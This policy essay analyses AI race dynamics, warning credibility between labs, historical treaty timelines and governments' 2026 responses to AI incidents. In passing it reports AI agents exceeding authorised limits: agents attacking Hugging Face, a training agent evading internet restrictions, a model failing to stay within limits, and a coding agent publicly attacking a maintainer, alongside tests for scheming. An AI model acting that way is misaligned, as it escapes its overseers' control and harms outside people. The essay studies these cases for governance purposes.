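The companies that build the most advanced models are likely to see signs of danger first, but outsiders have reasons to doubt their warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York Assembly member on technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Competitors have another reason to doubt a warning, because the company that issues it may take the lead if it persuades the others to stop.

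*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, analyses this suspicion mathematically for two hypothetical competing laboratories.

1. Each has a private early warning system, for instance a set of tests for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. It sees its own results but not the other's.
2. Each decides whether to start a safety project. The project is costly, and a laboratory that takes it on alone may lose its position in the race.
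3. Each also decides whether to show its evidence to its rival.
4. The rival has to judge whether the evidence is honest or exaggerates the risk.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Take a rival that puts the chance of imminent danger at 10% before it hears anything. An honest warning system raises the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. If b is the chance that the other laboratory would issue a warning whatever its system found, the rival's belief after a warning is

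0.1(0.9 + 0.1b) / [0.1(0.9 + 0.1b) + 0.9(0.1 + 0.9b)].

| Chance that the sender would warn regardless | Rival's belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 11% |

If the rival needs to be 30% sure before it acts, moderate suspicion is enough to make an honest warning useless. The sender can't solve this by insisting more forcefully, since a dishonest laboratory would do the same.

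The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so both set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to make them act together.

Rivals can fully believe a warning and still keep racing if each expects the other to continue. Suppose each of two laboratories would stop at a 20% risk if the other stopped too, but would stop alone only at 60%. A warning then convinces both that the risk is 40%. If they are already racing, each expects the other to continue, so both continue. If they had already stopped, the same 40% would keep them stopped, because each would expect the other to stay stopped.

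The other result concerns selective disclosure. A laboratory that wants to make a warning sound serious may share only its most frightening evidence. A rival that sees one alarming test can't tell whether it was the only test or the worst of twenty, and it trusts the evidence less once it suspects selection. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, for example because it has a similar model and could soon run the same test.

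That condition is a problem because laboratories with similar models are also nearly level in the race, which is when they have the most to lose by stopping. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that developers that learn they are far apart may compete less, but those that learn they are close may cut corners on safety to win. A company that publishes enough detail to prove its warning could also reveal how close its competitors are.

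These results depend on the laboratories deciding for themselves about safety and disclosure. An inspector both trusted could check a warning without passing on commercial secrets, and a government could order both to act at 40%. The paper offers a simple way to score early warnings, based on a published argument for why a model is unlikely to be scheming. Agreeing on the scoring method beforehand would make it harder to exaggerate later. Washington and Beijing would face much the same problem if they warned each other, and nobody could order both to stop.

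Would it help if nobody doubted the danger? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume exactly that. In their model two firms know how the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Each firm can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm wants to continue while

proportional growth in its profits > rate of disaster.

If another year of development would raise profits by 20% and carries a 5% risk of disaster, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. If the year would raise profits by only 5% and the risk is 8%, the firm prefers to stop, provided that its rival also stops. When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk equals the percentage gain in profits. Clear danger is then enough to make them stop, though they still take more risk than a single company might.

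The result changes when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long, neither may ever stop, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival noticed and followed. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low enough, both always race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes another delay, between when a company develops a capability in private and when others can observe it.

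A warning shot can even speed up a race if the competitors believe themselves better placed than their rivals, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A laboratory might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds superintelligence itself and 30% if its competitor does. If a frightening incident doubles both figures, the gap between them grows from 20 points to 40, and building it first seems even more important. On the paper's account, a warning is likely to be decisive only if it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example through laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

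*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium, and a state that feared catastrophe enough would have little reason to want to win. A single company that came to the same view could do much less. In Gan's illustrative model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing laboratories get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A shared limit on how much of their resources they may spend on research extends this to 69 months. If one laboratory slows down alone because of a warning, the others gain as much as before from hurrying, and the race doesn't slow.

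## How quickly have governments agreed once a danger was clear?

Governments could impose a limit on AI companies that no company would adopt alone, but the United States and China would first have to agree on it. After past dangers other than invasion, governments took from five months to more than a decade to agree. The quickest agreements mostly required states to share information, while those that restricted a valuable technology usually took years. In the timing condition, this delay is t_act, the time governments need to agree on a halt and enforce it.

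### How long past agreements took

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, studied several disasters and discoveries to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. The table includes its main cases.

| Danger | When it was clear | What governments agreed | Delay | What it bound states to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | Nothing; the Baruch Plan of June 1946 failed | None reached | Nothing |
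| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | Keep a direct line open between Washington and Moscow |
| Same crisis | October 1962 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 months | Stop all nuclear tests except those underground |
| Same crisis | October 1962 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 5 years 8 months | Not acquire nuclear weapons, or not help others to acquire them |
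| Ozone depletion | Hypothesis in June 1974, Antarctic hole in May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years from the hypothesis, 2 years 4 months from the hole | Freeze and then halve the use of the main CFCs |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | No treaty | None reached | Nothing |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Warn others of radioactive releases that may cross borders, and help to arrange emergency aid |
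| SARS | March 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 2005 | 2 years 2 months | Report possible international health emergencies |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | Action plan, September 2011 | 6 months | Nothing, because the plan was voluntary |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Nothing yet, because it is not in force |

These delays are counted to the day governments adopted or signed a text, which may be long before anyone has to obey it. The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989 and its first limits began that July, more than four years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Governments might have 16, 23 or 40 months of warning about AI, according to rough estimates based on METR's time horizons. A treaty whose first limits took as long to begin as Montreal's would be too late in all three cases.

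### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Several countries restricted spray cans, but the chemical industry delayed broader controls for about ten years. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. On this reading, the danger took eleven years to become clear (t_clear), and governments took another 28 months to sign the Montreal Protocol (t_act).

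Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted a profitable product, while the evidence was still incomplete. During the last weeks of the talks, research flights over Antarctica were collecting the strongest proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole, and scientists announced their findings about two weeks after the signing. The agreement is an encouraging precedent for people who want early limits on AI.

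But by 1987 limits on CFCs had become fairly easy to accept. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for the negotiations. The Option Space reports that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, found the science convincing and helped persuade an administration that generally disliked regulation. Governments also started with modest cuts and deepened them later. They have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990 levels.

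### Nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Other governments asked for the American reports and revised their own emergency plans. None pressed for a treaty, because the accident had harmed nobody abroad and the United States could fix the regulatory failures by itself. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, plant operators around the world modeled their own association on it.

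Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation on 28 April. On 26 September, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted one convention on early notification of accidents and another on emergency assistance.

The Option Space argues that governments would probably have taken much longer to agree in 1986 without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft a treaty. The IAEA could also work from voluntary guidelines it had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. Governments that have to start from scratch usually take longer. The Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example,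 took nine years to negotiate.

Fukushima got the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents, and the IAEA could still convene governments, yet they adopted only a voluntary plan. One reason may be that the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance. Switzerland later proposed stricter binding rules for reactor design, but in 2015 the other governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

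### Pandemics

COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted every country, but governments took almost two years to agree even to negotiate a treaty. They approved a text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. They formally adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The United States took no part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

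Governments got that far by postponing the hardest question. Countries are supposed to share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs quickly and, in return, get some of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Wealthier countries mainly want scientists to have fast, easy access to the data. Poorer ones waited a long time for COVID vaccines and want firm guarantees before they share anything. Under the World Health Assembly (2025) resolution that adopted the agreement, no country can sign it until an annex settles the terms of this exchange.

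Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but that month WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), whose headline wrongly says the treaty is signed, reported little progress after another round in September. The target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

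Governments have moved faster when they could revise existing rules. After SARS, they rewrote the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, in a little over two years. They amended the regulations again after COVID-19, and the changes took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them.

### Nuclear weapons

The destruction of Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders took seriously proposals that would normally have sounded naive. The most formal of these was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In another of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and co-authors conclude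 that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

China could see a halt to AI development in the same way, because it might preserve an American lead in chips and models. But it would also stop that lead from growing, so Beijing might still prefer a halt to losing the race.

Agreements came much faster after the Cuban missile crisis, with a hotline in eight months and a test ban in nine. For the test ban, the crisis helped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finish talks they had begun about four years earlier, in 1958.

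Boudreaux and co-authors argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to keep other states from getting them. Washington and Beijing may already share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from others, but that interest would lead them to nonproliferation rather than a halt.

### Policy windows and the five conditions

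In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why governments sometimes ignore a problem for years and then suddenly act. He described three "streams" that usually run separately: people coming to see something as a problem, experts working out possible solutions, and politics, which includes the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and people with a prepared proposal have a short time to get it adopted. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. Shultz was one in the ozone case, as was Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme and brokered many of the compromises.

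A disaster mainly draws governments' attention to a problem, and does less to give them workable policies or a shared aim. ChatGPT had a similar effect. It was released in 2022, reached 100 million users in two months, and made AI an urgent subject for governments, but they had few developed proposals to choose from and the major powers had no common aim. The British summit that followed ended in a non-binding declaration, although several countries did set up institutes to test AI models.

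The Option Space concludes from its cases that an event is most likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions are already in place.

| Condition | How it worked in past cases | How AI scores now |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | The IAEA could convene both sides of the Cold War and draft conventions within months | Weak. National AI institutes and a UN scientific panel exist, but no body has both the technical staff and the standing to draft and oversee a treaty |
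| Clear attribution | Scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, while governments still argue about the origin of COVID-19 | Mixed. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents, but people disagree about what it says about AI. A downloaded model would be harder to trace |
| Cross-border harm | Fallout crossed Europe, but Three Mile Island hurt only Americans | Low so far. The best-known attack was by one American company's agents on another American company. It could be very high later |
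| Aligned politics | DuPont and the Reagan administration both came to support limits on CFCs | Weak. The two leading governments each want to win, and their companies profit from going faster |
| Ready solutions | Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals | Partial. A draft treaty exists, but nobody has tried its inspections at full scale, and companies have no substitute for more capable AI |

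Of Kingdon's three streams (problem, solutions and politics), politics is furthest behind. Recognition of the problem is well advanced among researchers and the public, and work on solutions has produced a draft treaty and a good deal of research on inspections.

AI's situation resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl. The 2026 incidents alarmed many people, but the harm was mostly at home or small enough for each country to treat it as a domestic matter. If the comparison holds, one country could improve its inspections early on, and others might copy them after a worse accident. That sequence took seven years with nuclear power, and there may be less time with AI.

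The five conditions are only a rough guide. They can combine in 32 ways, and The Option Space examined only four cases in detail, chosen because people often cite them in discussions of AI. It also warns that the conditions overlap. The ozone case does not fully meet one of them, since governments signed before scientists had firmly attributed the hole to CFCs. States have also reached agreements without a disaster. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 before anything terrible had happened in either place, although few of them had to give up much.

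### Were the quick agreements quick because they required little?

Governments adopted a convention on notification in 1986, the same year as the Chernobyl accident. It obliges a government to tell its neighbours about an accident that might affect them, but leaves governments free to run whatever reactors they like and to choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. They took until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, to adopt a convention on reactor safety. That convention is also limited, since it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

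The test ban was similarly limited. It ended the superpowers' explosions that spread fallout over everyone, but both kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

Governments can also agree faster by leaving out the states that object. Campaigners and friendly governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Negotiators couldn't speed up a halt agreement this way, because it needs both the United States and China.

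The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that governments can reach a demanding agreement quickly. It forced a large industry to cut production, and governments signed it a little over two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. But most people who bought a refrigerator noticed no difference, and the companies that had made the old chemicals could sell the replacements. A halt to AI development would be harder to accept, because companies would lose the product they most want to sell and each government would give up a possible military advantage.

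States would have a good chance of agreeing to report dangerous AI incidents within five months, as they did for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. Some of the first steps in MIRI's *Summary* are similar, such as secure channels and notification of major training runs. Agreement on the halt itself would be fast by historical standards even if it took two years. Wartime coalitions required far more of their members than any of these treaties and sometimes formed within months, but usually after the enemy had attacked those members.

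### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

Governments could agree that a danger is real and still fail to cooperate if they don't know how much restraint is enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this in a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who weren't told that the game was about climate change.

1. The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and a separate €20 that they could lose but not spend.
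2. Each could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
3. Everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Neither was binding.
4. They then bought their chips. If the group had too few, each player suffered a loss.

The researchers ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each of them €15, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore did not make groups more likely to fail.

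The result was very different when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Nine groups bought so few that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. When both the loss and the number were uncertain, seven groups were certain to fail and three had an 80% to 91% chance of failing. Players who didn't know how many chips were needed proposed larger targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, but bought only about 77.

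If a group needs exactly 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6, get €0.75 back and avoid losing €15. Everyone knows that this is clearly worth doing, so the players can trust one another.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, and the group has already bought 150. Buying another expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the group as a whole gains €2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they all kept buying, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

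In general, if the loss is X, the expensive chips cost c, each chip pays every player b, and the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, players have a reason to keep buying only when

X / R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X / (c − b).

With the experiment's numbers, R can be at most 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changed near that limit. They compared five ranges centred on 150, with 100 students in each.

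| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 made every group fail.

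This matters for AI because nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. Even if Washington and Beijing were both certain that some level of capability would be fatal, either might still reason that its next training run probably won't reach that level, and that it will keep most of the benefits while the whole world shares the risk. Proof that a particular kind of system is the last safe one might remove this temptation, but clearer proof that superintelligence is dangerous would not.

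The same formula also gives some support to the hope that fear of extinction will bring states together. If the loss in the game had been €150 instead of €15, players would have had a reason to keep buying as long as the range was no wider than about 158 chips. The range of 100 to 200 is only 100 chips wide, well within that limit. A government that believed extinction was at stake might hold back despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. Laboratory experiments can't test this, because experimenters can't take more from students than they gave them. Even with the larger loss, buying nothing would remain an equilibrium, so each government would still need some assurance that the other was holding back.

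An early warning might help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds for disaster. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40, and over ten rounds the group had to pay enough into a common fund to prevent a disaster that would take 90% of what each player had left. Most groups knew at first only that the necessary total was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly received better information about the total.

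| What the players knew | Average chance of avoiding the disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not help. The precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups in each version, the higher success rate could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 needed to be safe, although this came to just $22 per player over the whole game. For AI, a warning precise enough to change behaviour would probably have to identify a specific capability or kind of training, and frightening incidents usually provide much less detail than that.

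Students playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments, which can spy on each other, punish cheating and negotiate for years. But the pattern resembles climate diplomacy. In 2009 governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts too small to do it. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, reached a similar conclusion from theory. He found that treaties can easily coordinate states around a known threshold when avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, but that coordination typically collapses when the threshold is uncertain.

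Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that states penalize countries that stay out of an agreement instead of relying on the fear of catastrophe. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so joining became the better choice once enough countries had joined. An AI treaty could similarly limit sales of advanced chips to non-members. This would work well on countries that import their chips but less well on the two leading powers.

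The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP could help in a related way because everyone knows what it is, even though nobody knows whether it is close to the real danger. But a government that slightly exceeded it would probably suffer no disaster, so other states would have to punish the violation.

### What could shorten the delay?

**Treaty text drafted in advance** would save some time. The IAEA's guidelines helped after Chernobyl, and the draft by Scher and colleagues could do the same after an AI disaster. But governments can have a text and still not agree. The pandemic agreement's main text has been ready since May 2025, and a dispute over who gets the vaccines is still holding it up. An AI treaty would raise similar disputes over whose companies lose most and who may end the halt. Diplomats could start negotiating these early, although governments seldom make painful concessions before they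 have to.

Building an institution early might save more time than drafting an agreement early. Even a modest international body that investigated AI accidents would give American and Chinese experts some practice working together, and it could later convene governments as the IAEA did.

**Commitments triggered by agreed evidence** would let governments debate their response before a crisis. Governments would promise now to take a particular step, such as pausing large training runs, if a specified event occurred. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Say It's 'Fatally Foolish' To Not Study Catastrophic Climate Outcomes* describes a similar proposal for a climate "emergency brake", a treaty that would require an emergency response if research showed that irreversible tipping points were imminent.

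A promise to pause only if specified evidence appears can appeal to governments that disagree about the danger. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of value by pausing, and its government thinks there is only a 5% chance that the evidence will ever appear. Its expected loss from making the promise is then 5 units. A government that fears the worst can therefore get a commitment from a rival that thinks the fears are exaggerated, because the rival expects never to have to pause.

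Once the event occurs and the promise becomes hard to keep, a government could deny that the evidence met the standard. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to prevent this by letting a single participant restore UN sanctions without a veto from anyone else. Britain, France and Germany began the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Any trigger for AI would need a judge whom both the United States and China had accepted beforehand, and it would have to be sensitive enough to work in time. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may give false alarms, fail to appear or come too late to act on.

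Incident reporting with set escalation criteria could help governments learn about a danger sooner. These criteria are rules for deciding which incidents officials must pass upwards, for instance to other governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws eight criteria from existing AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident, and whether the law excludes it, as many laws exclude military uses. Some events then go directly to the highest level even if they have harmed nobody yet, including theft of a model's weights and loss of developer control. For the rest, the assessor considers whether similar incidents have happened before, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss.

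Of ten incidents judged by these criteria, five qualified for international coordination, including the Chinese-linked hacking campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Two qualified only for an alert, including a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three qualified for neither. One of them, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, failed the first test because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A pandemic that someone had caused with AI's help could fail the same test for months.

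Gomez and colleagues found four common flaws in current rules:

- **Waiting for harm.** Under SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, an escape or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Health officials have to report a single case of smallpox at once.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Many small failures with the same cause may never reach a threshold that they would easily pass together. European rules for banks require them to add up related computer failures.
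- **Thresholds that nobody can apply in practice.** The EU's AI Act covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can't easily measure those in its data. SB 53 has clear numbers, such as more than $1 billion in damage, which are so high that they miss many serious cases.
- **Looking only for single events.** Harm that continues at a low level among millions of users has no obvious start. They propose an alarm that goes off when the rate rises unusually fast.

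Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers tested a framework they had designed themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently. The attack on Hugging Face was not among the ten. It would probably have qualified for immediate escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but only once the company noticed.

Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting because developers, who usually see the first signs of trouble, have the least reason to report them. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access even when it did no harm, the signs its staff noticed in May and June might have led to an outside investigation before the attack began. Washington and Beijing could share such reports through the incident channel they announced in September, if they agree on what the reports should contain.

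## What did governments do after the incidents of 2026?

By late November 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to slow AI development. These months are a partial test of the claim that evidence of danger will bring rivals together.

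### The companies

OpenAI was the first to slow down. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

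These pauses were short. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking ability, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Employees were pressing for restraint too. Staff at AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti credits Coxon with alerting lawmakers around the world to the danger. As the founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, Miotti has an obvious interest in saying so, but politicians did start to act that September.

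In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Three rivals had publicly agreed that AI was moving too fast, but the only action any of them promised was to let evaluators in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

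OpenAI soon paused again, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days the company announced that it would stop all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

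The pauses are better evidence for MIRI's hope than the endorsements are, because OpenAI lost time and probably money by pausing. They are also evidence against the simplest account of a race, in which no company ever slows down alone. But OpenAI was responding to faults it expected to fix, as a carmaker does when it recalls a model with bad brakes. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology would also expect such pauses.

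### The United Nations and the White House

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, lists the main events. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

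The Security Council can impose obligations on every member of the UN, which makes it one of the few bodies that could order a worldwide halt. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it couldn't impose a halt on either of them.

Aguirre, who leads the institute, welcomed these calls but wanted governments to go much further. He asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and close its market to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

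Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, since outsiders have had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of their incidents.

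### Bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the government to push for an international ban. Miotti calls it the first such bill in the world. He reports that within three days of Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. Even if all of them were MPs, they would be only about a ninth of the House of Commons, and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without the government's support.

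In Washington, Sanders and Casar proposed their own ban the same month, though it had little chance of passing. Support for restraint extends beyond the left. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance advising AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". This was not policy, and it left the companies to decide whether the advice applied to them.

Miotti wants a coalition much like MIRI's. Strong countries would ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements with one another, and use their control of chips to prevent anyone else from building it. He expects governments to move quickly once they understand the risk. But his plan begins with the United States and its allies and relies on "credible deterrence" against everyone else. If China did not join, Beijing would probably see the coalition as an alliance against China.

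In November 2026 another member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said neither could wait until 2027. According to VOA, she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote in the essay, dated 22 November, that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were. In January 2025 he had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

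### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, the most concrete AI result of the meetings.

The official announcements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

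Trade negotiators lead the AI dialogue between China and the US. China's Ministry of Commerce named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its leaders in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said they had already held a first session and would hold the next by the end of November. Both men are senior enough to get their leaders' attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt talks about safety.

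The two governments announced the incident channel without saying publicly what it was for. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, on 19 November, the details were still to come, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. By comparison, the 1963 agreement on the nuclear hotline specified the equipment and the route of the cable.

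In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

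The nuclear hotline was meant to reduce dangers like a misunderstanding between two systems. If a rogue American agent attacked a Chinese bank, for instance, Washington could call Beijing and explain that it had not ordered the attack. Such a call would be very valuable in a crisis, but a hotline is designed for states whose main worry is each other. Bessent has also mentioned topics closer to MIRI's concerns. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he said future talks could cover responses to AI agents nobody can control, and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons from criminals and terrorists.

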